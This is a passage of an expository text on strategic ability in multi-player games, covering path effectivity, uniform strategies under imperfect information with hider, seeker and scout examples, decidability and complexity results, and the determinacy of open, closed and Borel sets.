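The player can move from x to y and from y to x, but has no strategy that does both. In a real game, a memoryless player could combine the two moves and produce (xy)^ω. The stronger form of convexity in the theorem above requires this play, but the original condition does not, because xy^ω and yx^ω do not fit together.

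### How much we know about the single steps

The theorem's second condition concerns the exact sets of one-step games. For two players, we can replace this condition with the properties that Chen and colleagues found. No such list of properties is known for three or more players, so we also lack one for their sets of infinite plays.

If we care only about the exact sets of individual players and not of larger coalitions, the question has an answer for any finite number of players. Ciardelli proves that, with at least two players, given families are the players' exact sets in some one-step game if and only if

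- every player has at least one set;
- the union of a player's sets is the same for every player;
- if we pick one set for each player, all of these sets have an element in common.

The proof builds a game in which each player names one of its sets and an element. The game combines the elements by a group operation, such as addition in clock arithmetic. If the result lies in all the chosen sets, it is the next state. Otherwise, the next state is the first element, in some fixed order, that all the chosen sets share.

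We can try this on the token game from x, where both players have the sets {x, y} and {x, z}. We number the squares x, y and z as 0, 1 and 2. Each player now names a set and a number, and we add the numbers modulo 3. Suppose player 1 names {x, y} and 2. The token can reach y if player 2 also names {x, y} and 2, because 2 + 2 leaves remainder 1. It can reach x if player 2 names {x, y} and 1, because 2 + 1 leaves remainder 0. It cannot reach z, which is not in the set player 1 named. So player 1's action has the exact set {x, y}.

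Each player has six actions in this version and only two in the original, but the exact sets of each player and of the pair are the same in both. In general, though, the construction does not control what larger coalitions can do.

### Perfect recall and the later journal version

With perfect recall, a coalition may choose differently each time the token returns to the same state, so its outcome sets need not be regular, though they are still closed. Goranko and Jamroga gave conditions that every path effectivity function with perfect recall satisfies, but left to later work whether every function satisfying those conditions is such a path effectivity function.

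In the later journal version, a coalition's family also contains every set of possible plays that includes one of its outcome sets. The family therefore describes what the coalition can force, and no longer what it leaves open. These larger sets may violate regularity or limit closure, so the journal version requires only that each set in the family have a subset in the family that meets these conditions. It also adopts the stronger form of convexity.

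Adding supersets makes single steps easier to handle, because the corrected version of Pauly's theorem characterises guaranteed sets for any number of players. But the journal version's conditions still allow the example with one player whose only strategy is to stay. Adding all supersets of {x^ω, y^ω} to the player's family does not let the player move from x to y. We must also require that the full coalition can bring about every possible step, which corresponds to Pauly's maximality condition.

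Second, the journal version derives the theorem for perfect recall from the one for memoryless strategies by unfolding the game into its tree of histories and treating each history as a state. The token game then has infinitely many states, such as x, xx, xy and xyx. A play never visits the same history twice, so a memoryless strategy on the tree can make the same choices as a strategy with perfect recall on the board. Each play on the board corresponds to exactly one play on the tree, and the coalitions can force corresponding sets. Regularity on the tree therefore doesn't limit how often players can change their choice at a given square on the board. The remaining conditions are limit closure and a form of convexity that lets a coalition combine its choices after different histories.

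To get from the tree back to the board, we need one more condition, which the journal version does not state. A coalition must have the same choices after any two histories that end at the same state. Suppose the board has two squares, and player 1 chooses the next square in odd rounds and player 2 in even rounds. We can describe this as a game on the tree, where each history determines whose turn it is. But no game with just these two squares gives the players the same powers. In such a game, if player 1 can decide where the token goes from a square x in the first round, player 1 can do so whenever the token is on x, including in the second round. We would have to split each square into two states, one for each player's turn.

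### Models of "seeing to it that"

The journal version applies these results to stit models, a family of models from the philosophy of action named after the phrase "seeing to it that". These models represent time as a branching tree. At each moment, an agent's choices divide the plays that pass through that moment into non-overlapping sets. A group's choices are the intersections of its members' choices.

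The token game does not fit this description directly. From x, pushing and waiting both allow x^ω, so player 1's choices overlap. The two players can also force (xy)^ω together, using strategies whose individual outcome sets share uncountably many plays. Stit models cannot represent such joint power, because in them a group never achieves more than the intersection of what its members achieve.

But some stit models contain choices that no player in a step-by-step game could make. An agent might choose at the start between the set containing only x^ω and the set of all plays that eventually leave x. The second set is not closed, so it cannot be the outcome set of any strategy.

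Some versions of the theory rule out this example by requiring that an agent cannot yet choose between two plays that share the next moment. The play x^ω and a play that begins x x y both stay on x in the first round, so they must belong to the same choice at the start. Each choice then amounts to a set of possible next moments, and a strategy's successive choices determine a set of infinite plays.

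## A hidden coin, and a partner who has seen it: strategies under imperfect information

In all the games so far, every player could see where the token was. In the next game, a hider puts a coin in the left or right box, and a seeker opens boxes without having seen where it went. A wrong guess changes nothing, so the seeker can always try again.

- At s, the hider moves the token to L (coin on the left) or to R (coin on the right).
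- At L and R, the seeker opens a box. If the coin is there, the token moves to w. Otherwise it stays where it is.
- At w, the seeker has the coin, and the token stays there forever.

A seeker who could see the state could reach w without memory by opening the left box at L and the right box at R. But the seeker here cannot tell L from R, so without memory they must open the same box at both. If they always open the left box, the outcome set from s is {s L w^ω, s R^ω}, and in the second play they open the same empty box forever. A seeker with memory can open the left box first and the right box next, which gives the outcome set {s L w^ω, s R R w^ω}, where both plays reach w.

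A player with perfect information needs no memory just to reach a state, but here the seeker needs one bit of memory to record whether it has already tried the left box.

Every outcome set of the seeker contains one play for each position of the coin, s L^m w^ω and s R^n w^ω. The numbers m and n count the guesses up to the successful one, and are infinite if the seeker never finds the coin. A seeker who saw the coin could choose m and n freely. A seeker who cannot see it makes a first guess that is right for exactly one of the two positions, so exactly one of m and n is 1. The formula ⟨⟨seeker⟩⟩F w is therefore true at s whether or not the seeker can see the coin, but ⟨⟨seeker⟩⟩X X w, which requires m = n = 1, is true only if the seeker can see it.

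### Uniform strategies

For each player i, we write q ∼ᵢ q′ if player i cannot tell the states q and q′ apart. This is an equivalence relation. The player must have the same actions at both states, since a difference in the available actions would give the state away. Two histories are indistinguishable, written h ≈ᵢ h′, if they have the same length and player i cannot tell their states apart at any position. Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, defines uniform strategies as follows:

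- a memoryless strategy σᵢ is uniform if σᵢ(q) = σᵢ(q′) whenever q ∼ᵢ q′;
- a strategy with perfect recall is uniform if σᵢ(h) = σᵢ(h′) whenever h ≈ᵢ h′.

A joint strategy is uniform if each member's strategy is uniform with respect to that member's own relation. The outcome set out(q, σ_C) has the same definition as before, but a coalition has fewer strategies to choose from, and so fewer outcome sets.

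Because indistinguishable histories have the same length, a player with perfect recall always knows how many steps have passed. Such information is called synchronous. *Observation and Distinction Representing Information in Infinite Games* (Berwanger and Doyen, 2020) compares two kinds of finite machine for describing it. One prints an observation after every move, and the other reads two histories side by side and decides whether the player can tell them apart. The second kind can describe more situations. Suppose a hider moves a coin in every round, and from time to time somebody shows the seeker a full record of the moves so far. A machine can compare two such histories step by step, but a finite set of observations can't cover all the possible records.

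In the search game, s L L and s R R are indistinguishable by this definition, although a seeker who has opened the left box and found it empty knows that the coin is on the right. The strategy does not need to distinguish them, because s L L cannot occur if the seeker opens the left box first. Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Strategic Coalitions with Perfect Recall*, let players remember their own actions as well as their observations. This leaves the outcome sets unchanged, because a player can work out its earlier actions from its strategy and observations.

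Only members of the coalition have to use uniform strategies. Requiring outsiders to use them too would not change the outcome set, as long as the outsiders have perfect recall. An outsider with perfect recall can tell apart any two prefixes of the same play because they have different lengths, so a uniform strategy can still follow any given play in the outcome set.

The same argument shows that all the players together can still force any single play from a known starting state. They can't always do this with memoryless strategies. If a walker has to turn left in one corridor and right in another that looks the same, no uniform memoryless strategy produces the walk. For this reason, Goranko and Jamroga point out, some of their conditions on sets of infinite plays no longer hold under imperfect information.

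### Why a player cannot name the next state

In a turn-based game with perfect information, a strategy picks the next state. If the seeker's strategies did this, the seeker could pick w at both L and R. That would look uniform because the choice is the same, but it would mean opening the left box at L and the right box at R, which requires information the seeker does not have. To make a wrong guess, the seeker would have to name L or R as the next state without knowing which is the current one. The seeker therefore has to choose an action, such as "open the left box", as in simultaneous-move games.

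Alur and colleagues keep the turn-based form but let players choose what they will observe in the next state. Each player can observe some of the basic properties of a state, and the player's view of the state is the set of observable properties that hold there. A strategy maps each sequence of views to a view. A play agrees with the strategy if, whenever the player moves, the next state has the view given by the strategy.

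This works only if two conditions hold. First, a player's move may change only what that player can observe, apart from whose turn it is. Second, the moves available to a player may not depend on anything that player cannot observe. Opening a box violates the second condition, because the result depends on where the coin is hidden. We can fix this by splitting each guess into two steps. The seeker first points at a box, which is possible wherever the coin is and has a visible result. A referee, who sees everything and has only one available move, then opens that box.

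Alur and colleagues also allow a formula such as ⟨⟨seeker⟩⟩F w only if the seeker can observe whether w holds, because they consider the task meaningless otherwise. The definition of forcing does not need this restriction. A seeker who never learned whether a guess was right could still bring every play to w by opening the left box and then the right one.

### Success from the actual state and from every similar state

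Now suppose the search game starts at L, with the coin already in the left box, and the seeker has no memory. The uniform strategy "always open the left box" finds the coin, but the seeker has no reason to prefer it to "always open the right box", which would find the coin at R.

A coalition C has objective ability to reach a goal from the actual state q if it has a uniform joint strategy σ_C for which every play in out(q, σ_C) reaches the goal. It has subjective ability if the same strategy also guarantees the goal from every state q′ that the coalition cannot distinguish from q, so that every play in each out(q′, σ_C) reaches it. At L, the memoryless seeker has objective but not subjective ability to find the coin. A seeker with perfect recall has both, because trying one box after the other works from both L and R. If the game starts at s, the two notions agree because the seeker can distinguish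 s from every other state.

Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, distinguish a further case where the players know that some strategy works but not which one. The memoryless seeker at L is in this position because, wherever the coin is, one of its two strategies works. According to Bulling and colleagues, objective ability suits machines and programs, since a designer with full knowledge of the system can install the right strategy. Subjective ability is closer to what we usually mean when we say that a person can do something.

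For coalitions, we also have to decide which states count as similar. Bulling and colleagues list three options:

- the states that at least one member confuses with q;
- the states that every member confuses with q, so that the members could not rule them out even by sharing what they know;
- the states that can be reached from q through a chain of confusions, each by some member.

They use the first option as their standard, while noting that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

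### Planning with a list of possible states

The growing procedure from the railroad crossing no longer works on the states of the game. Suppose the seeker is memoryless and the goal is w. If we count success from the actual state, the procedure adds L and R, because the seeker can reach w from either in one step, and then adds s. But L and R require different actions, so no uniform memoryless strategy finds the coin from s. If we count success from every similar state, the procedure adds neither L nor R and stops at {w}. That is wrong for a seeker with perfect recall, who can find the coin. Jamroga shows that the fixed-point equation behind the procedure is not valid under imperfect information.

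For a single player with perfect recall, we can run the procedure on sets of states instead. Each set contains the states that the player considers possible, given its observations and its own actions. In the search game, the seeker's set changes as follows:

1. The seeker starts with {s}, and after the hider's move it has {L, R}.
2. If it opens the left box, it either finds the coin and has {w}, or does not and has {R}.
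3. From {R}, it opens the right box and has {w}.

The player always knows its current set, so the game of sets has perfect information, and the opponent decides what the player observes. The growing procedure starts with {w}, adds {L} and {R}, then {L, R} and finally {s}. A memoryless strategy in the game of sets is a finite-memory strategy in the original game, where the memory state is the current set. The method works for every goal whose success the player can observe.

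A game with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, so the new game may be exponentially larger. In general, checking a formula cannot avoid exponential time. Alur and colleagues prove that checking is EXPTIME-complete for formulas whose coalitions all have one member, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. A 1984 result by Reif implies that this holds even for one fixed formula.

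### One guess and a scout

In a stricter version of the game, the seeker has only one guess. The right box leads to w and the wrong one to l, and the token then stays there forever. Jamroga credits this game to Schobbens and presents it as a story about a robber, in which a guard sets a one-digit code for a vault and a wrong code sets off the alarm.

The robber should not count as able to open the vault, but the ordinary coalition formula is true when strategies need not be uniform. Adding "the robber knows that" in front of the formula does not help, because the robber knows the exact state before the guard sets the code, and so knows that the formula is true there. Fixing the problem requires changing which strategies are allowed.

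Now the seeker has a partner, the scout, who sees where the hider puts the coin and shares the goal w. Whether the two can force w from s depends on how they can use the scout's knowledge.

**Separate strategies without a signal.** If the scout can only watch, the seeker opens the same box wherever the coin is. The coalition has two outcome sets, {s L w^ω, s R l^ω} and {s L l^ω, s R w^ω}. Each contains a losing play, so the scout's knowledge does not help the coalition.

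**Separate strategies with a signal.** Suppose the scout can light a lamp or leave it off after the hider moves, and the seeker sees the lamp before choosing a box. The scout lights the lamp if and only if the coin is on the left, and the seeker opens the left box if and only if the lamp is on. Both strategies are uniform, and every outcome reaches w.

The scout has four strategies, one for each way of assigning "on" or "off" to the two positions, and the seeker also has four. Of the 16 joint strategies, two succeed wherever the coin is, two always fail, and the other twelve succeed for exactly one position. The two that always succeed use opposite codes, so if the scout follows one code and the seeker the other, the seeker always opens the wrong box.

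**One strategy based on pooled knowledge.** We can also treat the coalition as a single player who knows everything its members know together. This player opens the left box at L and the right box at R, even if there is no lamp. The outcome set of this strategy is {s L w^ω, s R w^ω}.

Pooling can thus let the coalition force sets that its members could not force with separate strategies. In a turn-based game, any set that the coalition can force with separate strategies is an intersection of sets that its members can force, one for each member. Without a lamp, the scout can force only the set of all plays, and every set that the seeker can force contains a play that ends at l, so no such intersection is {s L w^ω, s R w^ω}.

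The lamp helps the seeker only because the seeker knows the scout's code. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) shows that a player in a card game can infer which card she holds from her partner's action, but only if she knows the partner's strategy. The partner can rely on this inference only after establishing that she knows the strategy. The definition of forcing implicitly assumes such agreement. *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (Berwanger and Mathew, 2014) states the assumption explicitly: somebody plans the joint strategy centrally, and all the players know it.

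### A lamp that goes out

Let us add a step between the signal and the guess, in which the lamp goes out. When the seeker chooses, the room is dark whether or not the scout lit the lamp. A seeker without memory has to open the same box in both cases, so the coalition fails again. A seeker with perfect recall remembers whether the lamp was on and can follow the code, which requires only one bit of memory.

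The table shows whether the scout and the seeker can force w from s in each version.

| Coalition's strategy | No lamp | Lamp still on | Lamp has gone out |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate, memoryless | no | yes | no |
| separate, perfect recall | no | yes | yes |
| pooled knowledge | yes | yes | yes |

A single player with the scout's and seeker's pooled knowledge needs no memory here, because the scout can still see the coin when the seeker chooses. If the scout saw the coin only at the beginning, that player would also need to remember what the scout saw.

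Nested formulas raise another problem with memory. In a shell game that Bulling and colleagues describe, a shuffler puts a ball under one of two shells in full view of a guesser and then covers it. At the start, the guesser can force a win by remembering where the ball went. But the usual definition evaluates an inner formula at the current state alone, as if the game began there. Once the ball is covered, the guesser counts as unable to win, because the two possible states look the same to it. Under this definition, it is therefore true at the start that the guesser can ensure that it eventually wins, yet also true that the shuffler can ensure that at some point the guesser is unable to do so.

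Bulling and colleagues avoid this by evaluating formulas at histories, so that players keep their earlier observations when they choose a new strategy. The second formula is then false. They prove that the change makes no difference under perfect information, or when a strategy has to succeed only from the actual state. It does make a difference when a strategy has to succeed from every similar state.

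### How to pool knowledge

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, pool a coalition's information in order to decide which groups are responsible for an event. Their games are finite trees in which each state belongs to one player or to chance. The states of each player are divided into information sets, whose members the player cannot tell apart. To turn a coalition C into one player, they give it all its members' states. It confuses two of these states if and only if

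- the member who owns them confuses them, and
- on the way to both states, the members of C have passed through the same information sets of their own and taken the same actions.

At the seeker's turn, the coalition therefore also knows what the scout saw and did. Baier and colleagues explain why this is needed with a matching game in which player 1 chooses heads or tails and player 2 then chooses without seeing player 1's choice. If the two form a coalition but keep their old information sets, the coalition does not know what one of its members has just chosen.

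Under this definition, a member contributes only what it knew at its own turns, so a scout who watches but never moves adds nothing. If we give the scout a turn with only one possible action, which has no effect on the game, the coalition knows where the coin is.

A coalition is "forward responsible" for an event if it could have prevented the event by a strategy chosen in advance, and no smaller part of the coalition could have. In the game without a lamp, the scout (with its idle turn) and the seeker would be forward responsible for losing the coin. This is harsh if they could not communicate, and it is reasonable only if we take literally the assumption that coalition members share their knowledge.

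The main theorem, which depends on this assumption, is that a coalition could have prevented an event from the start if and only if, in every play where the event happens, the coalition or a part of it could have prevented the event at some point, given what it knew then. Without pooling, the coin game is a counterexample. At the scout's turn, the coalition knows where the coin is and has a strategy that wins from that point for each position of the coin. But the seeker has to choose different boxes under these two strategies, at states the seeker cannot tell apart, so they cannot be combined into one strategy for the whole game.

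Naumov and Tao also base a coalition's strategies on pooled knowledge. In one of their examples, three players vote for 0 or 1, and the majority decides where the token goes next. Players a and b want to reach a certain state. Each of them cannot tell the current state from one other state, so neither knows how to vote. That other state is different for each player, so together they know the current state and how to vote. *Distributed Knowing How* (2025) extends this approach to multi-step plans. In that paper, a group's strategy assigns actions to classes of states that the members cannot tell apart even by pooling their knowledge. A larger group can carry out the strategy of a smaller one it contains, because the larger group's classes are at least as fine.

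Jamroga calls coalitions that pool their knowledge "single agents in disguise". Any formula about them can be translated into one about individual players in a suitably changed game. The method with lists of possible states then applies, so pooling makes the problem decidable even with perfect recall. Whether it is reasonable to assume pooling depends on the system. Components on a fast shared network may come close to pooling their knowledge, but a scout who can send only one bit cannot share everything it has seen.

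### Why two players are harder than one

No algorithm can decide for every finite game whether a coalition can force a goal when its members have separate strategies and perfect recall. Alur and colleagues prove this for goals of the form "eventually p" in turn-based games, using a result they credit to Yannakakis. Berwanger and Mathew credit Peterson and Reif with showing that such games are undecidable for two cooperating players who want to reach a state.

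A player who acts alone needs only a list of the possible states. A partner's action depends on what the partner believes, so a player with a partner also has to consider the partner's beliefs about the state, the partner's beliefs about the first player's beliefs, and so on.

Berwanger and Mathew illustrate this with games in which two players lose unless they always choose the same action. Call the actions "wait" and "attack", and suppose there is a chain of histories

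h₀ ≈₁ h₁ ≈₂ h₂ ≈₁ h₃ ≈₂ …,

in which player 1 confuses h₀ with h₁, player 2 confuses h₁ with h₂, and so on. Let an attack at h₀ be fatal, so that both players have to wait there. Player 1 must then wait at h₁ too, because it looks the same. Since the players have to agree, player 2 must also wait at h₁, and therefore at h₂. The same argument continues along the whole chain. Far from h₀, both players may know that an attack would succeed, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels. They still have to wait.

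This is the coordinated attack problem. Two generals on separate hills can defeat an enemy only if they attack together, but their messengers may get caught. Each confirmation that arrives lengthens the chain of histories but doesn't break it. To attack safely, the generals need common knowledge that the attack will succeed, meaning it would succeed at every history that such a chain can reach.

Chains of this kind can simulate a computation. Berwanger and Mathew use rows of dominoes, with rules for which dominoes may stand side by side and which may stand on top of each other. For every correct row x, there is a history in which both players see the dominoes of x one after another. There is also a history in which player 1 sees x and player 2 sees a row y, but only if y fits on top of x. Player 1 cannot distinguish this history from the one for x, and player 2 cannot distinguish it from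 the one for y, so two links of the chain lead from one row to the next.

At the bottom row, the players cannot tell which of two states the token has reached. They therefore lack common knowledge of the state at the history for a row x exactly when a correct stack of dominoes leads from the bottom row up to x. If each row represents a computer's memory and the stacking rules represent its program, this amounts to asking whether a computation can reach a certain result. Deciding this for a given history takes only polynomial memory, because all the rows have the same length. But whether the players ever gain common knowledge of the state within a given part of the game is undecidable, because the rows may be arbitrarily long.

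Jamroga sketches a proof that uses a Turing machine directly. Two players cooperate against a third. Each level in the tree of histories represents one step of the machine, and the symbols on its tape lie on different branches. The opponent adds branches when the machine needs more tape. Uniformity forces the two players to treat neighbouring branches consistently. One of them handles the tape to the left of the machine's head, and the other handles the tape to the right. Together they can keep a certain property true forever if and only if the machine never halts.

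### What remains decidable

The problem is much easier for memoryless strategies, because a finite game has only finitely many of them. An algorithm can guess a uniform joint strategy, delete the moves that the strategy rules out, and check the remaining plays. For formulas with one temporal operator after each quantifier, Jamroga reports that checking is complete for the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with access to answers to NP problems. With perfect information, these formulas can be checked in polynomial time without that access.

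*The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) studies the same question for games described compactly instead of by a full table of moves. If a memoryless strategy has to succeed from every similar state, the algorithm guesses one strategy and checks it from each of them. If success from the actual state is enough, hidden information adds no difficulty for goals that concern only the next state, because only the joint action at the actual state matters.

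Deciding what a coalition can force in even a single step can be hard when its strategy must succeed from every similar state. When the game comes with a full table of moves, Jamroga gives a fast algorithm for coalitions of up to two players, but the problem is NP-complete for three or more. The proof encodes a logical formula, a list of clauses such as "x or not y", as a game in which each state stands for one entry in one clause.

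- Player 1 sees only the clause, and names one of its entries.
- Player 2 sees only the variable, and makes it true or false.
- Player 3 sees nothing, so the coalition has to succeed from all these states at once.

The coalition fails at a state if player 1 names the entry that the state stands for and player 2's value makes this entry false. Uniformity requires player 1 to name the same entry throughout a clause and player 2 to give each variable the same value everywhere. The coalition can therefore succeed if and only if some assignment of values makes every clause true. Neither player sees everything the other sees, and their choices have to fit together.

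#### When one player knows at least as much as the next

With perfect recall, the best-known case in which it is decidable whether a given group can win is hierarchical information. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) defines this to mean that the players can be ordered so that each can tell apart all the states that the players before it can tell apart. The paper can use this result to check properties that compare several runs of a system because the games it constructs for these checks always have hierarchical information.

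The coin game with a lamp belongs to this class if we let the hider see everything. The scout sees the coin and the lamp, and the seeker sees only the lamp. The scout can therefore work out what the seeker knows, and only the seeker has to guess what the other knows. If the seeker also had a coin that the scout could not see, neither player's information would include the other's, and the game would no longer be hierarchical.

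*Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (November 2026) describes the same boundary for the design of distributed systems. The players are processes, and their strategies are the programs that an algorithm is supposed to find. The problem is undecidable even for two processes that receive different inputs and cannot communicate. The paper attributes this to incomparable information that the processes cannot reconcile. A fixed order of the processes makes the problem decidable, and this condition can be relaxed by letting the order change during the run. For some other systems, in which processes share as much information as possible, the problem is undecidable in general but decidable in some cases, such as when the connections between processes form a tree.

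#### When everyone regularly learns the state

Berwanger and Mathew found a condition that requires the players to attain common knowledge of the current state infinitely often in every play. Between these moments, the players may lose track of the state and of each other's knowledge, but only for a finite time. The condition does not restrict who knows more than whom.

Suppose the hider hides two coins in each round, one that only the scout sees and one that only the seeker sees. After both have acted, somebody opens all the boxes in front of everyone, and a new round begins. During a round, neither player's information includes the other's. But chains of confusions have bounded length, because none can extend beyond the point where everyone sees the state.

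Berwanger and Mathew prove that if every gap in a game ends, the length of the gaps is bounded across the whole game. They can therefore translate the game into one with perfect information and finitely many states. It is easy to check whether a game meets their condition, but undecidable whether the players attain common knowledge of the state even once within a given part of a game.

When a game meets the condition, the goal is regular, and all the players can observe progress toward it, deciding whether the coalition has a winning joint strategy is NEXPTIME-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems for which an algorithm can guess a solution of exponential size and check it in exponential time. If the coalition can win, it can do so using finite-memory machines of at most exponential size.

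## A set of plays that neither side can force or prevent

When a seeker has a single guess, the seeker cannot force success and the hider cannot force failure. In the matching game, where both players choose at once, neither can force the result it wants. The cause in these games seems to be hidden information or simultaneous choice. If players instead take turns and see everything, and a coalition cannot force a set W of plays, can the remaining players always force its complement?

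The answer can be no even in a very simple game, in which two players alternately name 0 or 1 forever and player 1 begins. Five states are enough, with one to start and four to record the last digit and whose turn it is. Each play corresponds to one infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Larson's *A Brief History of Determinacy* (2010) recounts that Stanisław Ulam asked for which sets the first or the second player has a winning strategy in this game. He posed the question in the Scottish Book, a notebook in which mathematicians in Lwów collected problems.

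### Working backwards from the end

Suppose first that the game stops after four digits, and that player 2 wants them to form a binary number divisible by 3. To find out whether player 2 can force this, we work backward from the last move.

1. Player 2 names the fourth digit. It can complete a multiple of 3 unless the first three digits are 010 or 101.
2. Player 1 names the third digit. It can reach 010 from 01 and 101 from 10, but it can reach neither from 00 or 11.
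3. Player 2 names the second digit, so it can make the first two digits equal.

Player 2 can force a multiple of 3 by copying each of player 1's digits, because the digits x x y y form the number 12x + 3y.

The method works for every goal in a game with a fixed number of moves. We mark each final position with the winner. An earlier position gets the mark of the player to move if at least one successor has that mark, and otherwise the opponent's mark. Once the first position is marked, the player whose mark it has can win by always moving to positions with the same mark.

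Larson credits Ulam with the remark that this is essentially a theorem of logic. With two moves each, player 1 can force W if

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ (x₁y₁x₂y₂ ∈ W).

The negation of this statement is

∀x₁ ∃y₁ ∀x₂ ∃y₂ (x₁y₁x₂y₂ ∉ W),

which means that player 2 can force the complement.

*Unbeatable Strategies* applies the result twice to chess, first counting a draw as a win for Black and then as a win for White. It follows that either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. People often credit this to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess, but according to Larson, Zermelo stated it only indirectly and did not quite prove it.

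An infinite game has no last move, so we cannot start from the final positions and work backwards. We can still work forwards from a position where player 1 cannot force W. If player 2 is to move, at least one move leads to another such position, and if player 1 is to move, every move does. Player 2 can therefore prevent player 1 from ever being able to force W.

A play may belong to a set W even if player 1 could not force W from any position in it. For example, let W be the set of plays with only finitely many 1s. Player 1 cannot force W from any position, whatever moves player 2 has made, because player 2 could name 1 at every turn from then on. But if both players always name 0, the play is 000…, which belongs to W.

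### Constructing an undetermined set

A set W of plays that player 1 can't force and player 2 can't prevent must be uncountable. If W is countable, player 2 can list its plays and, at its nth turn, choose a digit that differs from the corresponding digit of the nth play on the list. The resulting play is not in W. In 1953, David Gale and Frank Stewart used a similar idea to construct an undetermined set, but with an uncountable list of strategies instead of a countable list of plays.

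The first step is to count the strategies. There are countably many histories, and a strategy assigns 0 or 1 to each history at which the player is to move. Each player therefore has as many strategies as there are infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. This number is the cardinality of the continuum, written c.

Every strategy's outcome set contains c plays, because each infinite sequence of digits from the opponent leads to a different play.

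**Step 3: list the strategies.** Since c is uncountable, we cannot number the strategies 0, 1, 2 and so on. To list them, we need the axiom of choice, which states that for any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one element from each. It implies that we can well-order any set, that is, arrange it so that every non-empty subset has a first element.

We well-order all the strategies of both players so that each has fewer than c predecessors. If a well-ordering lacks this property, we take the first strategy with c predecessors. Those predecessors occupy c places, each with fewer than c places before it, and we can reassign all the strategies to these places.

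**Step 4: reserve a play for each strategy.** We go through the list in order. When we reach a strategy, we have reserved fewer than c plays, but its outcome set contains c plays, so we can reserve one that is still free. We leave this play out of W if the strategy belongs to player 1 and put it in W if the strategy belongs to player 2.

**Step 5.** W consists of the plays that we reserved for it. There are no conflicts, because we never reserved the same play twice.

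The set W is undetermined because each of Player 1's strategies allows a play outside W and each of Player 2's strategies allows a play in W. Player 1 therefore cannot force W, and Player 2 cannot force its complement.

Step 4 requires no further choices beyond the list from step 3. There are as many plays as strategies, so we can index the plays by the same positions and always reserve the first suitable play that is still free. The construction therefore needs the axiom of choice only once, to well-order a set of size c. Gale and Stewart likewise started from a well-ordering of the real numbers, and they noted that their proof does not yield a definable set. For example, we cannot say whether the play 0101… belongs to W without first choosing an order, and the axiom does not provide a rule for constructing one.

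In 1962, Jan Mycielski and Hugo Steinhaus proposed an alternative, the axiom of determinacy. It states that every set of plays is determined when two players take turns naming natural numbers. This contradicts the axiom of choice, so mathematicians who adopt it must give up choice in its general form. Some games would still be undetermined, as *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean* (2025) points out, but their players choose from much larger sets of moves.

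### Neither the set nor its complement

With one reserved play per strategy, player 1 might still be able to force the complement of W. We can rule this out by reserving two plays for each strategy, one to put in W and one to leave out. Then neither player can force W or its complement.

*Determinacy and indeterminacy of games played on complete metric spaces* (2013) uses Bernstein sets to construct undetermined games. A Bernstein set and its complement each contain at least one element of every uncountable closed set. In the game with 0s and 1s, the outcome set of any single player's strategy is closed and uncountable, so no such strategy can keep the play inside a Bernstein set or outside it.

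Each player is nevertheless β-effective for W and for its complement. Whatever strategy player 2 uses, some play that agrees with it lies in W, and player 1 could follow that play if it knew the strategy in advance. Player 1 already sees each digit before replying to it, so it would need to know player 2's whole strategy, whereas a player in the matching game needed to know only the opponent's current choice.

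Whether a set is determined can also depend on which player is trying to force it. Let A be the set of plays that either begin with 0 or consist of a 1 followed by a sequence in W. Player 1 can force A by starting with 0, so A is determined from player 1's side. But player 2 cannot force A, because player 1 may start with 1, and player 2 cannot then force the rest of the play into W. Player 1 cannot force the complement of A either, because it would have to start with 1 and then keep the rest of the play out of W, which it cannot do. So A is undetermined from player 2's side.

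### Open and closed sets

A set of plays is open if its complement is closed. Equivalently, a set is open if every play in it has a finite prefix such that all plays with this prefix belong to the set. Gale and Stewart proved that open and closed sets are determined.

*Proof.* Let W be open, and suppose that player 1 cannot force it. Player 2 always moves to a position from which player 1 still cannot force W. If the resulting play were in W, one of its prefixes would guarantee W, and from there player 1 could force W with any moves at all. This is a contradiction, so player 2's strategy forces the complement. If W is closed, its complement is open, and the same argument works with the players' roles reversed. ∎

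This is the earlier forward argument. It failed for the set of plays with finitely many 1s because no finite prefix guarantees that no more 1s will follow.

Goals of the form "eventually p" are open and goals of the form "always p" are closed, so the theorem covers both the train's goal of entering the gate and the controller's goal of keeping it out. In *Gale-Stewart Games*, Soare (2016) proves the theorem for the game with 0s and 1s. The proof starts with the positions that guarantee W and uses a method much like the growing procedure.

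When there are only two possible moves, every position that joins does so after finitely many rounds. If player 2 has infinitely many moves, they may lead to positions that join in rounds 1, 2, 3 and so on. The position before them can then join only after all the finite rounds, so the procedure has to continue past those rounds. Larson reports that László Kalmár already numbered positions with such transfinite rounds in his work on games.

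### Regular goals and Borel sets

The set of plays with infinitely many 1s is neither open nor closed, because every finite sequence can continue into a play in the set or into one outside it. But the set is regular, and for regular goals on finite graphs, one side always has a winning strategy with finite memory, as in the game with two places to visit.

The most general of these theorems concerns Borel sets. These form the smallest family that contains every open set, the complement of each of its members, and the union of any countable collection of its members. Countable intersections of Borel sets are also Borel, because we can write them using complements and countable unions.

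For each n, the set of plays with at most n 1s is closed. The union of these sets is the set of plays with finitely many 1s, which is therefore Borel. For a more complicated example, consider the plays in which the share of 1s among the first n digits tends to 1/2. This means that

for every k ≥ 1 there is an N such that, for all n ≥ N, the share differs from 1/2 by at most 1/k.

For fixed k and N, the condition defines a closed set. Taking the union over all N and then the intersection over all k gives a Borel set, but no finite machine with a parity condition can recognise it. Player 1 can force this set by answering each of player 2's digits with the opposite digit.

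Gale and Stewart asked whether all Borel sets are determined. Philip Wolfe proved this in 1955 for countable unions of closed sets, and Morton Davis proved it in 1964 for the next level, which includes the example with the share of 1s. Jeff Paris added another level in 1972. There are uncountably many levels, and Donald Martin's theorem of 1975 covers them all: **every Borel set is determined.**

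In a later version of the proof, Martin replaces the original game with an auxiliary one in which the players also make commitments about how the play will continue. These extra moves simplify the goal, and a winning strategy for the auxiliary game yields one for the original. After enough replacements the goal is both open and closed, so Gale and Stewart's theorem applies.

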